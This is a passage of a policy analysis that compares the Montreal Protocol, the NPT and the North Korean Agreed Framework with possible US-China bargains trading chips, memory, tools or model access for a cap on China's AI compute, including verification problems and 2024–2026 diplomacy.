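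EIA, the campaign group that had also investigated the refrigerant factories, bought samples online from Chinese foam suppliers and found CFC-11 in them. It blamed the rules for making the legal alternative expensive. New building standards in 2012 had changed the requirements for foam, and from 2013 China was phasing out HCFC-141b, which foam makers had adopted in place of CFC-11. The fund was paying for that phase-out, so the treaty's limit on HCFCs may have helped to undermine its earlier limit on CFCs.

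China's delegates at first denounced EIA's report as baseless and complained that the group had gathered evidence illegally. But their government had already begun checking the companies EIA named. Between August and October 2018 it inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in the products of ten. It also found two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes between them. That November China told the other members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak", and it ran a second national campaign the next summer.

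The inspectors clearly missed most of the production, or arrived after it had stopped. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*, the extra emissions implied that factories were making 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, because foam releases its gas slowly. The first company China prosecuted paid a fine of 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and lost 1.4 million yuan in profits.

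Other members put pressure on China without cutting off its funding. Japan said it might struggle to keep up its contributions to the fund if illegal production continued. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*, China agreed in 2019 to report to the fund's committee on its enforcement, and the committee suggested that China hire an outside consultant to find out why the illegal trade had started.

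By 2021 the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling as before, although the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA briefing to OEWG43* (2021) noted that nobody knew the full scale of what had happened. Yang credits the crackdown for the decline, but adds that in 2023 and 2024 scientists detected rising levels of two more gases, HFC-23 and methyl bromide, and suspicion again fell on China.

The fund's auditors had checked that known factories closed, and most did. But the auditors could not detect small new plants in rural workshops, which scientists found only by measuring the air. The fund has been slow to address this gap, but in July 2026 its committee decided to pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

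### Peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for no weapons

Some proposals for AI limits copy the NPT, which came into force in 1970. The treaty let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, and every other member promised never to acquire one. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. In Article VI, the nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

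Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no amount, fund or schedule for sharing nuclear technology. A country without nuclear weapons agreed on joining not to acquire them, but then had to arrange its own contracts to buy a reactor. In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, so countries unhappy with the supply of technology could no longer threaten to let it lapse. Members can still leave at three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests.

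The exchange is difficult because the same plants can serve civilian and military purposes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and plutonium recovered from used fuel can go into a weapon. The treaty therefore requires non-nuclear members to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements and use seals and cameras between visits. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, in time to respond.

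The system checked what governments declared, which proved inadequate in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme there, part of it at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Most members have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

India made suppliers more cautious in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, but the explosion showed that a peaceful reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb. In response, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrict the sale of sensitive equipment, especially for enrichment and for recovering plutonium.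 In 1992 they also decided to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear activities to inspection.

Many developing countries consider these rules a breach of Article IV. They had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspectors, and then a group that most of them did not belong to decided what they could buy. In 2008 the group also exempted India, which has never joined the treaty, so India obtained much of what Article IV offers while keeping its nuclear weapons.

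Suppliers answer that Article IV protects only peaceful uses and doesn't oblige any company to sell a particular machine. They probably have the better legal case, since "fullest possible" leaves room for judgement and the treaty forbids supplies without inspection. But the complaint matters politically. Iran, for example, used Article IV to defend an enrichment plant that became public only in 2002.

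The renunciation has mostly held. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and North Korea is the only one of them that had promised under the treaty not to build any. It is much less clear that access to technology was the reason. Countries such as West Germany and Japan had American protection, and many others had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller, also a political scientist, argues that countries with nuclear power programmes rarely go on to build weapons, partly because other governments watch them closely and can threaten sanctions. If Miller is right, dependence on foreign supplies itself discourages countries from building weapons.

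### North Korea's freeze

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, after the Soviet Union had promised it power reactors that never arrived. In the early 1990s inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Agreed Framework ended the crisis. It set out an exchange in stages, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994):

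1. Within a month, North Korea would freeze its graphite reactors and related facilities, with IAEA inspectors watching.
2. Within three months, the United States would begin deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy that the frozen reactors would have produced.
3. An international consortium would build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. This type makes it harder to obtain plutonium for bombs, and North Korea would have had to import the fuel.
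4. When much of that work was complete, but before the key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would let the IAEA investigate its past production.
5. It would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were complete.

North Korea acted first, but only after President Clinton sent a letter of assurance. The terms were generous in generating capacity, since the three reactors North Korea froze, two of them unfinished, were planned to produce 255 megawatts and the new ones about 2,000. But the American promises were looser than the North Korean ones. The United States undertook to "make arrangements" for the reactors and to meet a "target date", while the freeze had a firm deadline. The United States had to wait for an answer about the missing plutonium, because the deal postponed special inspections of suspected waste sites for at least five years, according to the Congressional Research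 Service (2001).

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), which the United States, South Korea and Japan founded in March 1995, was responsible for supplying the oil and reactors. The oil often arrived late because Congress had to approve American money for it each year and many members disliked the deal. The reactors fell much further behind. Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, a few months before the target year for completion. The United States and North Korea never opened the liaison offices they had promised each other, and Washington did not ease its main trade sanctions until 2000.

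In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. KEDO stopped the oil shipments from December. Before the end of that month North Korea had expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT and restarted its reactor. KEDO suspended work on the new reactors in December 2003 and ended the project in May 2006, when they were about a third complete. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

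KEDO blames North Korea for failing for years to take the steps required of it. North Korea blamed the United States for the late reactors and for its hostility, which was hard to deny after President George W. Bush included the country in an "axis of evil" in January 2002. Some American critics of the Bush administration accept that North Korea cheated but argue that stopping the oil was a mistake because it ended a freeze that was working.

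There is good evidence that North Korea cheated. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, later confirmed that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied it with centrifuges for enriching uranium. The size of the programme in 2002 is less certain, and in 2007 an American intelligence official told Congress that the agencies had only moderate confidence that it still existed. The Framework covered enrichment only indirectly, through North Korea's promise to implement an earlier agreement with South Korea.

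The critics have a strong point about the freeze, which stopped plutonium production at the known sites for eight years. The CIA estimated in 2002 that the two unfinished reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms a year, enough for dozens of bombs. KEDO's only quick penalty was to stop the oil, but doing so gave North Korea a reason to abandon every limit at once, including the ones it was keeping.

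### The three bargains compared

| | Montreal Protocol (China) | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Agreed Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first? | Donors created the fund, then paid in instalments for verified cuts | Members without nuclear weapons, who renounced them on joining | North Korea, with oil due within three months and reactors years later |
| Could the supplier reverse the supply? | Future payments yes, equipment and know-how no | Fuel and spare parts yes, knowledge no | Oil deliveries yes, reactors until they were finished |
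| How did outsiders check compliance? | Factory audits and measurements of the air | Inspection of declared material, with wider access in some countries | Inspectors at the frozen sites, but not at hidden ones |
| Could the supplied good serve the restrained activity? | Hardly | Yes, above all enrichment and plutonium technology | Oil no, reactors only with difficulty |
| Did it hold? | Yes, with one serious breach that China largely corrected | Mostly, amid a long dispute over supplies | For eight years at the known sites, then it collapsed |

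The ozone treaty has the best record, and its suppliers had the least reason to fear that the technology they provided would be misused. Learning to make foam without CFC-11 does not help a factory make CFC-11. Nuclear exporters had to keep judging whether a customer would misuse its purchases, and their caution became the recipient countries' main grievance. The AI case looks more like the nuclear one, because the chips Beijing wants are the same ones a compute cap would count.

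However, the Agreed Framework failed even though the heavy fuel oil it supplied can't be made into a bomb. North Korea's freeze was easier to undo than China's CFC phase-out. Chinese companies dismantled their CFC equipment as the money arrived, so going back meant building new plants in secret. North Korea kept its reactor intact and could restart it within weeks. It kept the reactor in case the United States defaulted, and would have been reluctant to dismantle it before the promised replacements were ready.

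The response to cheating also differed. When illegal CFC-11 production threatened the treaty's central achievement, the other members demanded reports and inspections but kept the fund open. Patience was less risky in their case, because an extra year of CFC-11 emissions delays the recovery of the ozone layer slightly, while a year of undetected enrichment might give a hostile state a bomb. The CFC-11 makers were also private companies that China's government had its own reasons to shut down, whereas North Korea's government ran the secret programme itself.

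Three cases are too few to establish a general rule. The ozone treaty combined verified payments, dismantled factories, outside measurements and harmless supplies, so nobody can tell which mattered most. It also had the easiest task, since Chinese manufacturers could still sell refrigerators made without CFCs. North Korea's leaders may have believed that only nuclear weapons would keep them in power. If so, even prompt deliveries of oil and reactors might not have persuaded them to disarm.

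## What has China asked for in talks on AI?

At the United Nations, China argues that richer countries should help developing ones build and use AI. In its talks with the United States, it wants Washington to stop restricting its access to chips and chipmaking technology. It has not publicly offered to limit its own compute in return for either. In the ozone, nuclear and Korean agreements, by contrast, one side said what restraint it would accept and the other said what it would supply.

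### Help for developing countries

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The initiative states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and calls for helping developing countries and giving them a greater say in AI governance. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It does not name the United States, which had tightened its chip export controls the day before the announcement.

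In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning the skills, equipment and institutions that a country needs to use AI. More than 140 governments co-sponsored it, including the United States. The resolution encourages governments to share knowledge, train people, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so suppliers can refuse terms they dislike. Article 4.5 of the climate convention goes further by requiring rich countries to take "all practicable steps" to promote technology transfer. General Assembly resolutions are also not legally binding.

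China soon presented itself as one of the suppliers. In September 2024 it promised to run ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

In July 2025, the government published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at an annual AI conference in Shanghai. The plan supports building data centres, computing power and clean electricity, especially in poorer countries, and encourages the countries that lead in AI to help others catch up. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and listed the short supply of computing chips among the obstacles. Xi promoted the organisation again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025.

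Unlike Article 4.7, none of these texts makes a commitment depend on support. The climate convention could include such a clause because it gave developing countries duties, such as compiling emissions inventories. The AI texts contain only principles and encouragement, so governments have no commitments to make conditional. If the UN ever negotiated binding limits on AI, developing countries could easily turn this language about assistance into a condition, and China would have a long record of supporting them. This is a guess, since nobody has seriously proposed such a negotiation.

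### The UN's proposals for a fund and shared compute

UN advisers have been more specific than China about who should supply what. In September 2024 an expert body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a global fund for AI, through which countries that could not afford their own compute would share compute, data and trained models. The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted the same month, only asked Guterres for options on voluntary financing.

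In 2025 he proposed a fund with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. Contributions would be voluntary, whereas industrialised countries pay assessed shares into the Montreal Protocol's fund. In February 2026 he was still appealing for the money. Even $3 billion would buy only 100,000 top AI chips if each cost about $30,000, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. That is less than 4 per cent of the stock that Zakaria estimated for China alone in April.

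Governments have agreed more readily on institutions that only study and discuss AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on its governance. Neither distributes money or chips, so the UN has not yet created a supply of either that a developing country could make a condition of its own restraint.

### China's statement on special treatment at the WTO

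On 23 September 2025 Li told a meeting at the UN in New York that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO). This treatment gives developing countries easier rules, such as longer deadlines for cutting tariffs. China kept the benefits it already had, and its trade officials stressed that it was still a developing country.

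The statement applies only to the WTO, so China can still ask for special terms in AI talks, but doing so would now be more awkward. If Chinese negotiators argued that the United States owed them chips because China was a developing country, the Americans could ask why a country too advanced for new trade concessions needed help with its most competitive industry.

In its dispute over chips, China complains that American controls discriminate against it and disrupt supply chains. It has not relied on the argument in Article 4.7, which concerns help that one country owes another. China objects that Washington is interfering with a sale. Lifting the controls would satisfy that complaint, which includes no suggestion that China should accept a limit on its AI in exchange.

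### Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to talks in November 2023. The two governments issued separate short summaries. American officials described the discussion as candid and constructive and said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected strongly to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Those restrictions included controls on AI chips.

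Geopolitechs adds that China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI matters. This suggests that Beijing saw the meeting as part of its wider relations with Washington. The diplomats could complain about chip controls but were less well placed to discuss how to test a dangerous model.

The talks did not become regular. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 a planned second round of talks never took place, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Three research assistants at Fudan University's centre for AI governance wrote this account, which helps show how Chinese specialists see the talks but does not state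 government policy.

### The request for memory chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China wanted the United States to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Unnamed sources said Chinese officials had told experts in Washington about this, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng's team had raised it in trade negotiations. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) describes the request as part of a broader trade deal, two days before a deadline for reaching one. Neither government published the request, so the only evidence is what these sources told the press.

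Memory was a natural request because the controls made it harder for Chinese companies to produce their own AI chips. Huawei can design a processor, but without enough HBM it cannot sell many that compete with Nvidia's. Semafor reported that one person told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". Washington extended the tariff truce on 11 August without announcing any change to the HBM controls.

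At about the same time, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying a finished American chip, Nvidia's H20. Washington had just allowed the H20 back on sale when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security flaws in it. Chinese companies had bought many H20s before the American ban, so the chip had been useful enough. But H20 purchases took orders from Huawei, whereas imported memory would have helped Huawei fill its orders.

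### The Beijing summit and the H200

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May. Its spokesman said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention chips or limits.

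Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, had described a narrower purpose. He told CNBC that the two governments would draw up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Terrorists and criminals are a convenient subject for such talks because both governments can oppose them without accepting restrictions on themselves.

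It is unclear whether China asked for chips in Beijing. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said export controls were not a major topic. Trump first said the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, "didn't come up", then said that it did and that "something could happen on that". These statements all come from the American side.

The H200 was already available in principle. During the visit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. If ten companies had bought their full allowance, China would have received 750,000. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so that many chips would have increased the total stock in Zakaria's April estimate by more than a quarter. Fudan University reported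 that Nvidia had not delivered any by 25 May.

Trump said China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan researchers accept that this was part of the reason, since Chinese-made chips already accounted for more than 41 per cent of domestic shipments in 2025. But they also blame the American conditions on revenue and testing. Sending the chips through the United States for tests raised fears of tampering in China. By accepting these terms, Beijing would also have recognised Washington's authority over its supply chain rules.

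The researchers conclude that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. China refused the H200 on terms that did not restrict its total compute, and chips supplied in return for a compute cap would come with even more conditions. The American government would presumably want to know where the chips were and who was using them, and it could stop deliveries if it suspected cheating.

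Still, the refusal may reflect the terms of this offer more than a general objection to American chips. The H200 was already a generation behind, and the offer included no promise of later chips. A company that rebuilt its software around Nvidia's products could have lost its supply if Washington changed its policy, as it did with the A800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2025. Chinese companies had also been willing to rent better American chips abroad. Beijing allowed this while discouraging purchases, perhaps because renting did not make Chinese data centres dependent on American hardware.

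The summit also loosely linked chips to minerals. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, describes the easing of restrictions on sales of chips such as the H200 as part of a mutual de-escalation over the previous six months. China had suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. It thus had something to offer in return for easier access to chips, but that was relief from its export controls rather than a limit on AI.

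### New York and Washington, September 2026

In mid-September Bessent said he was willing to discuss shared AI risks with China, including risks from open-weight models, which anyone can download, and from closed models. On 20 September he and Greer met He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists AI as a topic of the talks, after trade and the implementation of earlier agreements. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

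Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Both sides announced the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough. The leaders also extended the trade truce, which had suspended tariffs and export restrictions between the two countries, until 10 January 2027.

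An incident channel requires little from either government. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company's network, for example, Beijing might use the channel to say that the attack was an accident and that it had shut the agent down, without having to reveal how much compute the developer owned. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that American experts at a Brookings Institution event in October likewise recommended starting with technical exchanges on safety testing and sharing limited information about incidents. One of them, James Andrew Lewis, rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because governments lack the data needed for such negotiations.

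Because the same officials are in charge of trade and AI, each government could easily offer a concession on one in return for a concession on the other. Bessent's department also directed and wrote the November rule on remote access, together with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The arrangement could help China link chips to AI safety, but it could also make safety another issue in the tariff dispute.

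### China's draft controls on its own technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, along with 12 solar and five biomedical ones. China had last made a comparable move in 2020, when it added algorithms to the list after Trump threatened to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* explains the new draft in detail:

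- The controls would restrict the export of core technology, such as weights and source code, for models with at least 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max already exceed the threshold.
- Design technology for AI chips would also come under control if the chips use 14-nanometre or more advanced production methods, or the kind of packaging that joins a processor closely to its memory.
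- Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other exports involving open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences.
- Foreign customers could continue to use restricted models through apps, websites and online services.

Reports differ on how China would treat exports of models trained on data it considers important to national security. According to The Straits Times, exporters could still apply for a licence if such a model met the size or ranking threshold. KSL reports that China would ban exports of these models' core technology, as it would for AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure.

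Suppose a Chinese developer has a restricted model and a customer in Jakarta. The developer needs no licence if the customer sends questions to servers in China. Copying the model to a data centre in Singapore for faster responses counts as an export, which needs a licence. That licence could be automatic if the developer owns the data centre, but a developer renting space from a foreign company might have to wait for approval.

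The United States closed off remote access to chips a month later, while China's draft leaves remote access to models open. Each government keeps control of what it has more of. China can do this while allowing remote access because remote customers never hold a model's weights.

The commerce ministry said the controls would prevent misuse, including attacks on infrastructure by non-state groups, and help keep AI under human control. It said they were not aimed at any country. Security is probably a real motive, since the thresholds apply to the most capable models. But the chip-design rules also protect Chinese companies' commercial secrets, and a licensing system gives Beijing something to withhold in a dispute. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that China was showing it would not stand still just because relations with the West had steadied.

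The draft would restrict what Chinese developers send abroad, but not the size of the models they train or the number of chips they use. It is also awkward for China at the UN, where China has opposed technological monopolies. The exemption for open-source work reduces the contradiction, because many Chinese developers publish their weights and poorer countries could keep using them. But a company that stopped publishing its best models would need permission to sell them for use on a foreign customer's own machines.

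China required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the day it published the draft. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor website, reports that Reuters expects restrictions on selected AI products to follow new controls on Chinese robots, which take effect on 29 December.

### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 17 November, a day after the United States published its rule on remote access, China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The ministry said the rule contradicted understandings between the two leaders and threatened the stability of semiconductor supply chains, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation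 after Nvidia saga* identified the "understandings" as the trade truce. The ministry did not threaten to withdraw from the AI dialogue, although it had an obvious opportunity to do so two days before the leaders met.

They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent had said beforehand that a dialogue there would cover sharing methods of testing AI and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Accounts of what the leaders themselves agreed vary:

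- Chinese state media reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
- Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.
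- Trump said that both he and Xi wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint, which cites Fox News.

The main evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's statement, because neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks, as VOA points out. Xi's reported remark is consistent with the agreement but more general. Trump's remark about regulations is harder to interpret, since he told the same summit that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. No published account mentions a request for chips or an offer to limit compute.

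Bessent also said that China had placed few orders for the H200 and was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. His department had helped write the new controls, so he had reason to present them as working.

China did not carry out its threat. On 24 November it extended its pause on export controls for gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. Letting the pause lapse would have allowed it to retaliate without announcing anything new. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said Beijing was showing patience while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options". China may be waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule. The Institute for Progress had expected rented chips abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

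*中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gives 27 November as the date for the next AI dialogue. Neither government is known to have confirmed that it took place. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* cites a December report in the South China Morning Post that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the trade truce expires, and AI regulation is reportedly on the agenda.

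### Trade, safety and compute

The requests that China made or joined in making fall into two groups, which it has kept apart since 2025.

| Date | Request | Context | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | An end to US restrictions on China's AI sector, including chip controls | Talks on AI risks | Chinese government |
| August 2025 | Looser controls on HBM | Trade deal | Unnamed sources in the press |
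| September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and an incident channel, agreed with the United States | AI safety | Both governments |
| 17 November 2026 | No restrictions on remote access to chips | Trade truce | Chinese government |
| 19 November 2026 | Joint work to keep AI under human control | AI safety | Chinese government |

China has raised chip controls in talks devoted to AI risks only in Geneva, and it is not known to have offered anything in return there. Its known requests for access to chips since then have all concerned trade. When it has spoken about safety, it has asked for communication and cooperation, which require little from China and do not require the United States to supply anything.

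China has not publicly tied any request to a limit on compute, but this is weak evidence that it would refuse such an exchange. The United States is not known to have proposed a limit, and a government rarely says what it would want in return for a concession that nobody has requested. Negotiators may also have discussed more in private than has been reported. The August 2025 request became public only because people with knowledge of it spoke to journalists.

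The Fudan researchers come closest to connecting chips with AI safety, calling the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. On this view, Washington cannot expect much trust in talks about shared dangers while it tries to keep China's AI industry behind. That argument could lead to a formal exchange of chips for limits, but they propose only gradual consultations on specific technical issues.

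### Chinese views on slowing AI

American AI companies spoke more directly about restraint than either government did. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the development of its most advanced models, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, supported him. China's foreign ministry rejected the companies' calls for a slowdown the same week and warned against "spreading panic", according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能"共同风险"* (2026). The ministry said that countries should work together to make AI open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone.

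Chinese advisers elaborated on this at a forum in Hong Kong, according to The Free Press Journal. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, which has continued to innovate under strict safety rules.

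A call from American companies to slow down would not persuade Beijing, because these companies lead the market and a slowdown would keep them ahead unless China could go on catching up in the meantime. Anthropic has also lobbied for tighter chip controls on China. Amodei and Altman said that they had slowed their own companies' work, and Altman added that this had set OpenAI back considerably against its competitors, but Chinese officials have no simple way to check these claims.

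However, neither adviser opposed all restrictions. Gong wanted the law to require companies to report AI incidents, and China and the United States to agree on what counts as one. Gao accepted limits on systems that could go beyond what their designers intended or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross such a line.

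Xue's point is a problem for Gao's approach, which depends on recognising dangerous behaviour in time. A compute cap would not have this problem, because inspectors can count chips before anyone trains a model on them. But it would restrict a lot of harmless work, which Gao wanted regulators to avoid.

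## What could be exchanged for a limit on compute: chips, tools or models?

Inspectors could check a compute cap by counting chips, but Beijing would first need a reason to accept the cap. The United States and its allies could offer advanced chips, the memory used in them, chipmaking tools, or access to American AI models.

Chips are an odd thing to offer in exchange for a compute cap, because every delivery adds to the total that the cap restricts. The exchange can still make sense if the cap leaves room for growth, since imports would let China reach it sooner. Even under a cap at today's level, China could replace old chips with new ones that use less electricity. According to a figure cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the number of operations a chip performs per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At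 that rate, a chip three years newer does the same work with about a quarter of the electricity.

| Offer | What China gains | How long the gain lasts | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Does it make a cap easier to break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | More compute at once | A few years | No, but it can stop deliveries | Yes, if China hides some |
| Rented compute | Use of chips in foreign data centres | Until the contract ends | Yes, almost at once | Hardly, as the supplier can measure use |
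| HBM | More and better Chinese-made chips | As long as those chips last | No, but it can stop deliveries | Yes, if the chips go undeclared |
| Chipmaking tools | The ability to make chips | Many years | No, but it can withhold parts and servicing | Yes, more than any other offer |
| Model access through an interface | Use of a stronger model | Until China's own models catch up | Yes, almost at once | Only indirectly |
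| Model weights | A copy to run and adapt | Until China's own models catch up | No | Only indirectly |

### Finished chips

Advanced chips are hard to stockpile. As Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each generation becomes outdated within years or even months, so a company that wants to compete has to keep buying. A supplier can therefore put pressure on a buyer by refusing to sell new chips, even if it cannot retrieve the ones it has already sold.

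A delivery also matters less as the buyer's stock grows. By the Institute for Progress's estimates, 460,000 H100-equivalents would be a tenth of China's current stock but only about a twentieth of its expected stock in 2027.

The supplier runs the risk that some of the chips end up in undeclared data centres. A cheating government could divide a training run among several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a run split between 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and suggest that a government could easily afford it even if the split added 30 per cent to the cost. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, which is too little to stand out.

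Suppliers could reduce this danger by selling chips that work well only in small groups. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a chip that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. Such a group could serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Belfield also suggests that countries could sell chips with limited networking to states they would not trust with ordinary ones.

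The limit on connections between chips would have to be strict, because the slower connections of Nvidia's A800 and H800 did not stop Chinese companies from training large models on them. Inspectors would also need regular access to check that nobody had rewired the chips. But such an offer would fit a cap on training better than a cap on total compute, because China could have many more chips for everyday use without being able to train much larger models.

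### Rented compute and memory

A data centre owner can end a rental contract and keep the chips, and also knows a good deal about what the customer is doing. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that providers already record the type of chip, hours of use, power drawn and network traffic, mostly for billing. Of the 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips that Ansari rates, this record-keeping is one of the few that governments could use today.

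Telling training apart from other work is harder. Software has done this with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of AI model, but only where customers had no reason to hide anything. Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when customers split a training run across several providers.

A supplier of rented compute can cut off future use, but a Chinese developer that spends three months training a model in Malaysia and then loses its contract still has the model. The supplier would also have to report the hours used, because a cap that covered only chips on Chinese soil would miss them. The American rule of November 2026 created a licensing system that could in principle make each renewal depend on China's compliance, although Washington wrote the rule to deny access.

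High-bandwidth memory is an intermediate case. Selling it would let Huawei finish more of its own processors, and the supplier could not switch those processors off. But memory sales are easy to count. An H100 contains 80 gigabytes, so 8 million gigabytes could supply at most 100,000 chips with the same amount of memory. Inspectors could compare that ceiling with the number of new chips China declared. This check would miss chips made with Chinese memory, which is one reason the offer will be less useful if CXMT solves its manufacturing problems.

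### Chipmaking tools

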